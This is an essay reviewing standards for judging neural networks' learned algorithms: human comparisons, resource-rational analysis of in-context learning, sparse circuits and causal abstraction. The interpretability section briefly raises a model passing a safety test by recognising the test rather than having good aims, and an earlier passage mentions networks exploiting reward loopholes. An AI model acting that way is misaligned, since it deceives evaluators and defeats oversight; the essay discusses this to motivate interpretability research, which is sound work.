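Extra task demands could become an excuse for every failure. Millière and Rathkopf count a failure as auxiliary if its cause lies outside the parts of the system that produce its successes. Researchers can test this by removing the extra demand or by examining the network's internals. If the model still fails without the demand, the demand doesn't explain the failure.

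Millière and Rathkopf call a second bias mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence if its method differs substantially from the human one, even when it does as well as people or better. They imagine a model that has learned a general algorithm for addition that is different from ours. (Language models do add differently from people, though how general their method is remains in dispute.) They argue that the method should be judged by whether it works on new sums, which a table of memorised sums could not handle. The Clock is a real example of a nonhuman method that works on new sums.

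One could reply that human thinking is the only available standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking in language and the models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept that the search has to start from human abilities, but deny that these set necessary conditions. They also want the question to remain open to evidence. If reasoning were defined to require neurons, a computer would fail whatever experiments showed. They therefore compare people and models at the level of the algorithm, and expect researchers to revise their list of abilities as they learn how models work. Some of the resulting categories may fit models but not people.

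I find nothing in this that rescues the human method as a requirement.

Their own test is whether a method is general. This is close to the standard of the best possible solution, and both leave open which inputs should count.

### Fair comparisons

Psychologists who study infants and animals met these problems long ago. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface. They may drop toys because they control their hands poorly. Fair tests can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some signs but never the syntax, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

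Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends the same "species-fair" approach for machines. Researchers can give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or choose different test materials for each. For instance, some image classifiers label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" with high confidence. These classifiers must choose from a fixed list of labels, and when people had to choose from such labels too, they chose the machine's label more often than chance.

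*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) found that another apparent difference between people and networks disappeared with different test images and better matched conditions. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks past a critical size. The accuracy of networks had seemed to decline gradually, but the patches used in that comparison came from experiments on people.

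Funke and colleagues also show how easy it is to overestimate the similarity between an algorithm and human thinking. They trained a network to distinguish closed outlines from open ones. It was right 99.95 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for people. People are thought to do the task by following the line around. Yet the network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour of the lines, while people still scored about 91 percent with white lines instead of black. Another network, which could use only small patches of each image, reached nearly 90 percent, largely by detecting the loose ends of short lines, so the task did not require following the outline.

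Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that critics of neural networks judge them against an inflated picture of human competence, a bias Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". Critics object that networks need too much data, misclassify images designed to fool them, can't be interpreted, and exploit loopholes in their reward instead of solving the problem. To illustrate the first objection, the Go program AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his lifetime. Buckner answers that people learn from far more examples than common sense supposes, that their decisions are opaque too, and that they are notorious for exploiting rewards. These replies show that critics need to measure the human side of the comparison, which is the weakest part of the Potemkin studies. They don't establish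 that networks think like people, and Buckner doesn't claim that they do.

### Nested sentences

The verb "holds" in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car" must agree with "man", although "cabinet" is closer. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested seven early language models on such sentences. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that the models were almost perfect without the words "near the cabinet" and worse than chance with them. People generally did better.

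Andrew Lampinen replied that the comparison was unfair because the human participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. He put a few example sentences before each question to give the models a similar orientation. With two examples, the 7-billion-parameter version of a model called Chinchilla did at least as well as people, and the 70-billion-parameter version did better than people on almost all the structures. Lampinen's models were larger than those in the original study, so the examples may not explain the whole difference in results. But going from two examples to eight improved both models significantly, which suggests that orientation mattered.

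These results are now outdated. Lappin cites a 2025 argument by Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen that current models generally surpass people on linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to large amounts of earlier text, while human memory is limited.

This superiority is a problem for judging algorithms by their resemblance to people. People struggle with "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", and linguists usually blame limited memory rather than ignorance of grammar. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) objects that nothing in the design of language models suggests a similar split between competence and performance, since there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how they handle such sentences. That is a good reason to doubt them as theories of the human mind, but not to prefer an algorithm that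 fails on these sentences. Anyone who scores a model by its resemblance to people has to decide whether it should match their knowledge of grammar or their performance under memory limits.

### Scrambled alphabets

If abcd changes to abce, people usually say that ijkl should change to ijkm. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) reported that GPT-3 matched or surpassed people on most of the analogies tested, including puzzles of this sort. But the ordinary alphabet is common in the training data, so GPT-3 may have used a procedure that works only for the familiar order. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) proposed checking for this with counterfactual tasks, which change a familiar assumption but keep the reasoning the same, as in arithmetic in base 9. A general procedure should work about as well on the changed task, so a drop in accuracy suggests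 that the procedure is tailored to the usual version.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell applied this check to letter strings in 2024, using reordered alphabets and invented symbols. According to the summary in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), people generally coped with the new alphabets and the GPT models struggled. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability was less general than people's.

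Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributed GPT-4's errors to difficulty with counting instead. One of their alphabets begins x y l k w b f z t n j r. If x y l k changes to x y l w, then f z t n should change to f z t j, because j is one place after n in the list. Harder problems use a step of two places, which gives f z t r. GPT-4 did significantly worse than people on these problems, but about as well when it could write and run code to find the positions of letters. Of its remaining errors, 46 percent followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39 percent of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

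Webb and colleagues concede that people don't need to write code to find the next letter in an unfamiliar order. Millière and Rathkopf side with them, and note that people can glance back at the alphabet. But the new alphabet was arguably meant partly to test this skill, so the code may have supplied some of the missing ability.

The best newer models have largely closed the gap. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the scrambled-alphabet problems to five newer models in November 2026. GPT-5.4 solved 99.2 percent of the one-step problems and 97.3 percent of the two-step problems. At its lowest reasoning setting, it solved 89.3 percent of the one-step problems, which fits Millière and Rathkopf's point about computation. Other models did much worse, and GLM-5.3 solved only 29.5 percent of the two-step problems. All the problems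 used one scrambled alphabet that had been public for years, so some models may have trained on it.

In the earlier study by Webb and colleagues, people scored 51.5 percent on the two-step problems. Nobody concludes from this that people can't reason by analogy, so a critic who drew that conclusion about a model with the same score would need to explain why the two cases differ.

### Output, method and error

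A network can resemble people in its answers, its method, or its mistakes. The network that classified outlines gave human-like answers without a human-like method. Lappin describes a subtler case from a 2026 study of how natural sentences sound. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. But when a picture came before the sentence, models gave fewer extreme ratings, while people's ratings hardly changed. People seem to ignore the picture, but the models don't filter it out.

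The arguments for the human standard need different kinds of resemblance. If people matter as the example of general competence, a network has to match the range and quality of their answers, by whatever method. Training on human text also favours human-like answers, since the loss measures only outputs. Anticipating a network's mistakes does require human-like errors. A shared method would make shared errors more likely, but none of these arguments needs it for its own sake. (Whether people can follow an explanation of the network is a separate matter.)

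Mancoridis and colleagues prove that human exams are valid for models if models and people have the same set of possible misunderstandings. That condition is sufficient but not necessary. An exam would also be valid for a model with no misunderstandings, or for one whose nonhuman misunderstandings always led to a wrong answer on the exam. Researchers who knew how models typically go wrong could write keystone questions for them. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) also question the assumption that models should take tests made for people, in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*.

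Researchers can measure how human-like an algorithm's errors are. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared wrong answers to ARC puzzles from people and from two language models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. For each wrong answer, the researchers searched for a small change to the correct program that would reproduce it. They found one for about half of the human errors and 51 to 63 percent of the machine errors.

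Human and machine errors both often came from rules that were simpler than the right one or fitted only some of the examples. The most common type used the wrong feature, such as recolouring the rightmost shape when the rule was to recolour the rarest. For the two model settings that were more accurate than people, a classifier could not reliably distinguish the machine errors from the human ones. However, the search covered only programs close to the correct one, so it would tend to miss the strangest errors.

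People and models also failed on different puzzles. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between different model settings. A person's own sense of difficulty would therefore be a poor guide to which puzzles a model will get wrong, even if the model's wrong answers look familiar.

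## Judging the algorithm by the network's own limits

A more lenient standard compares a learned algorithm with the best one that the network's architecture, data and training allow. By this standard, guessing about nodes too far apart for two layers to connect would not count against the transformers that Ye and colleagues trained on graphs.

How lenient this standard is depends on which limits count. Those transformers also failed on chains short enough for two layers to handle. If only the architecture counts as a limit, that failure is a fault. If the data count too, the failure is excusable, because the training graphs rewarded the edge-counting heuristic. If the learning rule and the random starting weights also count, the network could not have turned out differently, so there is nothing to criticise.

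### From bounded rationality to resource rationality

Psychologists faced this problem first. Economists had long assumed that a rational person works out the expected benefit of every option and picks the one with the highest. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, objected that people have neither the time nor the computing power for this. He proposed that they "satisfice", taking the first option that is good enough, as a seller might accept the first offer above a set price. Satisficing is one form of bounded rationality, a term that now covers many departures from perfect rationality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes.

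In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson introduced rational analysis, which explains behaviour as a good adaptation to a goal and an environment. The researcher specifies both, assumes as few mental limits as possible, derives the best behaviour and compares it with what people do. If they differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, credit this approach with explaining several apparent biases, since people's habits may suit environments that differ from the laboratory. But a method that assumes almost no mental limits can't explain mistakes caused by a shortage of time or memory.

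Lieder and Griffiths therefore build the limits into the definition of the optimum. They borrow an idea from AI research, the bounded-optimal program, which does at least as well as any other program the same machine could run. A machine can always meet this standard, because its program is compared only with others it could run. Researchers often apply the idea by scoring a procedure on its expected benefit minus a penalty for the computation it requires.

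Suppose a careful way of doing sums is right 99 percent of the time and takes 10 seconds, while a quick way is right 95 percent of the time and takes 1 second. A right answer is worth 1 point. If each second subtracts 0.01 points, the careful way averages 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 points and the quick way averages 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94. If each second subtracts only 0.001 points, the careful way averages 0.98, which is higher than the quick way's 0.949.

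When computation is penalized more heavily, the quick method's extra errors don't indicate a defect. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long made a related complaint about the research on cognitive biases that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the 1970s. Gigerenzer (2024) argues in *The rationality wars* that when people's judgements departed from logic or probability theory, these researchers faulted the mind and never the standard they were using. Calling a heuristic biased means comparing it with an ideal calculation while ignoring the time and effort that calculation would take. In chess, neither people nor computers can calculate the optimal course of play, so it would be odd to call every departure from it a bias.

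Gigerenzer doesn't think optimisation under constraints solves the problem. In many real decisions, such as whether to launch a new product, nobody can list all the possible outcomes, so there is no well-defined optimum with or without constraints. This objection applies less to studies of small networks, where researchers choose the loss and generate the data themselves.

### Memorising and generalising

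The most detailed attempt to apply rational analysis to networks concerns in-context learning, in which a network adapts its predictions to examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers in three settings. In each setting they drew D tasks from a broad distribution, with D ranging from 4 to 4,096, and built all the training sequences from those tasks.

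In the first setting, a task is an urn with its own mix of ball types. The network sees balls drawn with replacement from one urn and predicts the next ball. In the second, a task is a linear rule, and the network sees inputs with noisy outputs and predicts the next output. In the third, a task is an item with a label of 0 or 1. The network sees a series of blurred items with their labels, then a new blurred copy of one of them, and predicts its label.

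Wurgaft and colleagues compared the networks with two predictors, each Bayes-optimal for a different prior. The memorising predictor assumes the task is one of the D training tasks, and the generalising predictor assumes it could be any task from the broad distribution.

| Setting | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | Works out which training urns could have produced the balls, and averages their stored mixes | Counts each type of ball, adds one to every count, and predicts in those proportions |
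| Linear regression | Averages the stored rules, weighted by how well they fit the examples | Ridge regression |
| Classification | Matches the last item to the stored items and ignores the rest of the sequence | Matches the last item to the others in the sequence and copies their labels |

With few training tasks, the networks soon behaved like the memorising predictor, and with many they behaved like the generalising one. With an intermediate number, they generalised first and later switched to memorising, losing some of their ability to handle new tasks. This order is puzzling because the memorising predictor almost always has the lower training loss, so we might expect training to produce it first.

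The proposed answer treats training as if an ideal reasoner were weighing two hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them depend on how well each predicts the data and how probable each was beforehand. Wurgaft and colleagues add two assumptions about networks: that they learn from data with diminishing returns, and that they favour simple solutions. The result is

η(N, D) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

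Here η is the log odds in favour of memorising, and N is the number of training steps. ΔL(D) is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the generalising predictor's. The exponent α sets how quickly returns diminish, and γ is a constant that scales the evidence.

The last term, log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), accounts for the difference in complexity between the memorising and generalising predictors. K_M and K_G are the lengths, in bits, of the shortest programs for each, and the exponent β sets how heavily length counts. No procedure can compute the shortest program in general, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and stored data with four standard compression programs and used the smallest result.

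The formula gives memorising a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) and generalising the rest, and the network's predicted output is the weighted average of the two. With made-up values of α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.1 and a complexity term of 10, η is 0.1√N − 10. After 2,500 steps, η is −5 and memorising has a weight of 0.7 percent. After 10,000 steps the two weights are equal, and after 22,500 memorising has 99.3 percent. Generalising, the simpler predictor, has more weight at first because the complexity term is fixed, while the evidence for memorising grows with N.

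The formula implies that the switch is abrupt, because small changes in N or D have a large effect when η is near zero. It also implies that the time before the switch grows faster than the number of tasks. In the made-up example, doubling the complexity term moves the switch from 10,000 steps to 40,000. More tasks take more space to store, and they also shrink ΔL, because a long enough list of tasks covers the broad distribution almost completely. If ΔL becomes tiny, the network may generalise throughout training.

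The networks behaved much as the formula predicts. Wurgaft and colleagues tested 72 combinations of setting, network width, sequence length and problem size, each with 11 training runs, and fitted only α, β and γ. On average, the formula explained 97 percent of the variance in the networks' predictions in linear regression. Its agreement with the networks was 0.92 in classification, and its rank correlation with them was 0.97 for balls and urns (1 is perfect on both measures). These figures cover sequences from the training tasks, not new ones, and exclude the earliest part of training, when neither predictor describes the network well.

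*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* calls the generalising solution non-Bayesian because it isn't optimal for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that we should ask under what assumptions it is Bayesian. For a learner that favours simple programs and uses data inefficiently, generalising can be optimal even though memorising has the lower training loss.

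### Four algorithms from one architecture

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), the last of whom also worked on the earlier study, examined the networks' internal workings as well as their outputs. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from ten-state Markov chains, where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. They varied the number of chains in the training data.

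They found four algorithms, each close to a different Bayes predictor. The predictors differ in their prior, which covers either the training chains (memorising) or all possible chains (generalising), and in whether they count single states or pairs of consecutive states. After the sequence A, B, A, B, A, a generalising predictor that counts single states would favour A, because A is the most frequent state, while one that counts pairs would favour B, because B has followed A every time. The memorising predictors use the same counts to work out which training chain produced the sequence, then apply that chain's stored probabilities.

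All the networks began by generalising from single states. With fewer than about 94 chains, they then memorised, at first using single states and gradually shifting to pairs. With more chains, they suddenly switched to generalising from pairs. Up to about 7,000 chains, they still memorised eventually if trained for long enough. Above that number they would apparently never memorise, although the 7,000 figure is an extrapolation and a second method gave about 5,000.

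Two circuits handle the pairs. The generalising circuit uses the first attention layer to record which state came before each position, and the second to find earlier occurrences of the current state and read off what followed them. The memorising circuit averages the network's codes for all the pairs into one vector that identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues patched in the vector from a different chain's sequence, the network predicted according to that chain.

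The upper threshold is the kind of limit this standard needs. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that decodes the vector meant that memorising stopped being worthwhile at a tenth as many chains.

The lower threshold depends instead on which circuit predicts better early in training. That circuit gets more of the learning signal and leaves less for the other, regardless of which would eventually predict better. Gibson and colleagues tested this by slowing the generalising circuit's learning, which roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network each chain's identity, which speeds up memorising, raised it tenfold. In 64 runs with 94 chains and different random seeds, networks either generalised from pairs early or failed to do so within 50,000 steps.

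I think this race makes it hard to call the outcome rational. Networks with the same architecture, the same kind of data and the same learning rule learned different algorithms, and they can hardly all have learned the best one available by any single measure. If we also counted the speed of learning as a limit, a poor algorithm that happened to be learned faster could qualify as optimal.

### Fit without design

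Biologists know how easy it is to see more design in an adaptation than is there. In the direct-fit argument from neuroscience, network training and learning in the brain are compared with evolution. Natural selection produces wings and eyes without understanding aerodynamics or optics. Training likewise fits weights to data, and observers may mistake the result for an elegant design.

Suppose a network learns from thousands of points on a sine wave between −5 and 5. It can predict new points in that range about as well as the formula would, and a researcher could find something resembling a sine function in its activations. Its predictions fail outside that range because it has only interpolated between examples. The activations resemble a sine function because the researcher used one to generate the data. If a brain or a network samples a complicated world densely enough, interpolation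 may be all it needs.

This fits the claim that learners adapt to their data, but it undermines the inference from good behaviour to a neat internal procedure. It also casts doubt on the assumption that capacity is scarce, since a human brain has more than 100 trillion adjustable connections. The patching result shows that Gibson and colleagues' networks use an internal code for the chain, so their argument doesn't rest on resemblance alone. Urns and Markov chains follow short rules, though, and training on ordinary text may not favour such tidy predictors.

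### Can the standard find fault with anything?

In the example of the sums, a defender of the quick method can deduct 0.01 points per second, and a defender of the careful method can deduct 0.001. If researchers may choose the constraints after seeing the behaviour, they can make almost any behaviour count as optimal. Gigerenzer makes this charge against economic models, noting that all sorts of behaviour are consistent with some utility function, even though no utility function predicted the behaviour.

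The same objection applies to *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026). They gave language models puzzles in which two of several variables determine an outcome. With few variables, the models mostly tested one pair at a time. With more, they tended to go through the evidence and eliminate pairs, except on puzzles where each piece of evidence rules out little. On those, the Qwen models almost never switched and the DeepSeek models switched moderately. Hu and colleagues call the behaviour resource-rational, arguing that testing pairs is the better choice if keeping track of the remaining pairs takes more resources. But they never measured resource use separately for the two strategies, so it is hard to say what result would have counted against this claim. Their best statistical model of the choice between strategies also had a pseudo-R² of only 0.16, where 0 means no improvement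 over a constant guess.

Even a precise constraint may be the wrong one. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) discuss a small network that can classify four points in two ways. It can use an input that directly separates the classes, which takes two neurons, or give each point its own neuron. It uses the separating input when the separation is large and one neuron per point when it is small. Earlier researchers had explained this by which solution the network learns faster. Whittington and Dorrell show that a penalty on the network's energy use gives the same result.

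The best reply is that researchers must measure the constraints independently and use them to predict new cases. Whittington and Dorrell's own programme starts from facts about brains that nobody chose to suit a theory, such as that firing uses energy and that firing rates can't be negative. These few constraints, combined with the demands of a task, predict how individual neurons respond in several brain areas.

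Wurgaft and colleagues partly meet this demand. They measured complexity by compressing the predictors, without reference to what the networks did, and held out 20 percent of the combinations of N and D to check the fit. However, the held-out combinations came from the same grid as the rest, and β, which sets how much complexity matters, was fitted to the networks' behaviour. In three classification conditions, the formula failed to predict that networks would memorise a few items, so the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five. This is the kind of adjustment the objection is about, though they reported it openly and made it only in those three conditions.

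Some of the formula's predictions also failed, which at least shows that it is testable. It implies that networks will eventually memorise completely whenever that lowers the loss, but many levelled off first. Gradually reducing the learning rate helped in only some runs. When the number of tasks was varied, the last two switches departed from the formula because the networks moved towards memorising too slowly.

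The preference for simplicity is also in some doubt. An earlier study trained networks on many simple artificial languages, found that they could then learn related languages from few examples, and concluded that they had acquired a prior for simplicity. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that the benefit came from useful mechanisms that the training languages required, such as a counter, rather than from the languages' simplicity. Training on a single language that required such a mechanism could help as much as training on 5,000 languages. The benefit disappeared in a type of network that can't easily learn to count. The networks in this study were not transformers and were trained differently, so the result doesn't refute Wurgaft and colleagues, but it shows that an apparent preference for simplicity can have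 another cause.

Gibson and colleagues come closest to meeting the demand, because they changed the proposed constraints directly and the threshold moved as expected. They showed which limits shape the algorithm, but not that it is the best algorithm within those limits.

An algorithm falls short by this standard if the same network can be shown to learn a better one. Some of the sorting networks that Gatmiry and colleagues trained can sort lists longer than those in training, and they differed from the rest only in their starting weights. The other networks' failure on longer lists therefore can't be attributed to their architecture or data. On lists of the training length, however, the other networks don't fall short.

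## Explanations judged as readable algorithms that match the network's causes

The most ambitious researchers in mechanistic interpretability want explanations like the Clock for every network, meaning algorithms that are short enough to read and whose steps correspond to real causes inside the network. This standard rules out the readable but false account of modular addition in which the network subtracts 113 from large totals. It also rules out a log of every multiplication, which would be true but unreadable.

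The main argument for the ambition is that a model's behaviour can be a poor guide to what it is doing internally. A model may pass a safety test because it has good aims or because it has recognised the test, and it could give the same answers either way. Supporters compare the problem to debugging. A programmer who prints a few values at a time learns slowly and may misread them, while a debugger that shows the program's whole state can expose several false assumptions at once.

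Supporters also expect future models to differ greatly from current ones. Developers who know only that a safety method has worked so far can't tell when it will stop working. If they know why it works, they have some chance of noticing that the reason no longer applies.

Nobody has a rigorous definition of full understanding, but researchers can measure progress towards it. For example, they can replace a network's activations with the ones an explanation predicts and see how much performance falls. At the end of 2025, every existing method still scored zero on the strictest tests of this kind.

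### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make networks more readable by changing how they are trained. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many other neurons. Ordinary "dense" networks are hard to read partly because their concepts are spread out in this way.

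The networks learned from Python code. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the network frozen at its average value. Circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense network with the same training loss. Deleting a circuit's few parts while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on the task.

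The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. The first is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

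Another circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two, which depends on whether the list sits inside another list. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head compares the average with a threshold. Suppose an open bracket counts as 1, everything else counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. In a text of ten symbols, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so the network closes both lists correctly. If the nested list grows to 20 symbols with no more open brackets, its average falls to 0.1 and the network should wrongly close it with one bracket.

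Gao and colleagues found that the complete network does make this mistake on long lists. It also closes a flat list with two brackets if an earlier comment contains an unmatched one. Dense networks of similar ability make the long-list mistake too. These findings are the best evidence in the study, because the explanation led the researchers to errors they had no other reason to look for.

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense networks of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that sparse networks will never match the most capable models. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They also tried training a sparse network alongside a dense one, with translators between their activations. When they changed the sparse network's signal for which quotation mark to use and translated the change,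 the dense network became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

For interpretability, training a network with few weights seems to matter more than deleting weights afterward. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that deleting weights from trained vision transformers made their circuits slightly larger on average. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that in networks trained with few weights, a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense networks. But dense networks may be less tangled than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the ordinary neurons of dense networks are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as the features from sparse autoencoders,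 which are separate networks trained to re-express activations as a few active features.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

A circuit can be small, readable and accurate even if the network doesn't use it. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with networks trained on simple stories and again found that sparse networks tended to have smaller circuits. But Drori also searched for a circuit that would follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when", a pointless task that the network had never learned. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 percent accurate. A circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

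A search that is free to delete any of thousands of nodes can evidently build a new mechanism from the nodes that remain. In some of Drori's circuits, a node played a different role than in the full network. One circuit had lost the attention pattern that the full network uses to find the name.

Drori then tested how the circuits generalise, using sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender. The full network was right on 81 percent of such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule, but many of the circuits were wrong on nearly all of them.

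Drori points out that these results count against the search method, not necessarily against sparse training. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero, and thinks that using their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given larger but more faithful circuits. A reader of the post suggested deleting random or deliberately awkward selections of the supposedly irrelevant nodes. A real circuit should keep working under all of these deletions, while one that depends on a particular combination of deletions should fail. The bracket result has stronger support because Gao and colleagues confirmed its predictions on the complete network.

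### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction makes the demand for matching causes exact. It describes an algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and asks whether some translation turns the network's states into values of those variables. The translation has to respect interventions:

translate(network after a change) = algorithm after the translated change

Changing the network and then translating the result should give the same outcome as translating the change and making it in the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) stresses that this equation alone doesn't specify where in the network each variable is. Constructive causal abstraction, a stricter version that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined in 2019, specifies this by dividing the network's parts into separate blocks, one for each variable, with an extra block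 for parts that correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it first computes s = a + b and then adds c. To test this by patching, the researcher records the activations thought to hold s during a run on (4, 5, 6), where s is 9, and inserts them into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the researcher is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

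An output of 12 would not establish that the activations hold a + b, because the network would also output 12 if they held b + c or a + c. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two of them raises the total by 6. Taking the recorded activations from (4, 6, 9) instead would give a different output for each of the three sums.

| What the overwritten activations hold | Output with values from (4, 5, 6) | Output with values from (4, 6, 9) |
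|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore run many such tests and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. This is a common measure of causal faithfulness, the degree to which changing a network's internals has the effects that an explanation predicts.

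Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to find variables that a network encodes as directions across many neurons. The method applies a reversible transformation, called the alignment map, to a layer's activations, overwrites some of the transformed values, and then reverses the transformation. Training starts with an arbitrary map and adjusts it to make the network's outputs under these interventions match the algorithm's as closely as possible. In the original method, the map could do little more than rotate the activations.

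### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Passing every test would identify the correct explanation if only one explanation could pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether this is so on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Several algorithms compute XOR. One outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 and they are not both 1. Another checks separately for the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and outputs 1 if it finds either.

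The researchers first looked for circuits, then for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. In a second search, they started instead from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where the algorithms' variables fit. Both algorithms passed every intervention test, and together they could fit the network in 159 ways.

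As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

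Not all of these explanations are real rivals. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, yet a network with a backup pathway could contain both. Their circuit test also runs each circuit alone, and Drori's nonsense task shows how little that can prove. It is harder to dismiss the finding that two different algorithms passed all the interventions, which are supposed to tell such algorithms apart. (Researchers have also published conflicting accounts of a single trained network.)

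### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, then under five assumptions any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it, at least for activations taken from real inputs. The assumptions are fairly mild:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
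- Each layer's activations still contain enough information to identify the input.
- At each layer, some set of activations leads to any given output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task.

The addition example shows roughly why this works. If a layer's activations identify the input, a powerful enough map can recover a, b and c from them and compute s, whether or not the network does. The map is then doing the calculation that the researcher attributes to the network. When the researcher inserts s = 9, the map only has to convert the result into activations that make the network output 12, and the assumptions guarantee that such activations exist.

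Sutter and colleagues then showed that a training program can find such maps in practice. They gave language models from the Pythia family sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm chooses the name using a single internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time or in reverse.

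With a complex enough map, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size almost perfectly, even though their weights were random and they could not do the task. The two smallest models never learned the task even after full training, but the algorithm still fitted them, though less accurately. The largest model, with 410 million weights, started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with the most complex map the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly from the beginning.

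The proof guarantees that a map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the map will work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. This suggests that the map had partly memorised the training names.

### Restricting the translation

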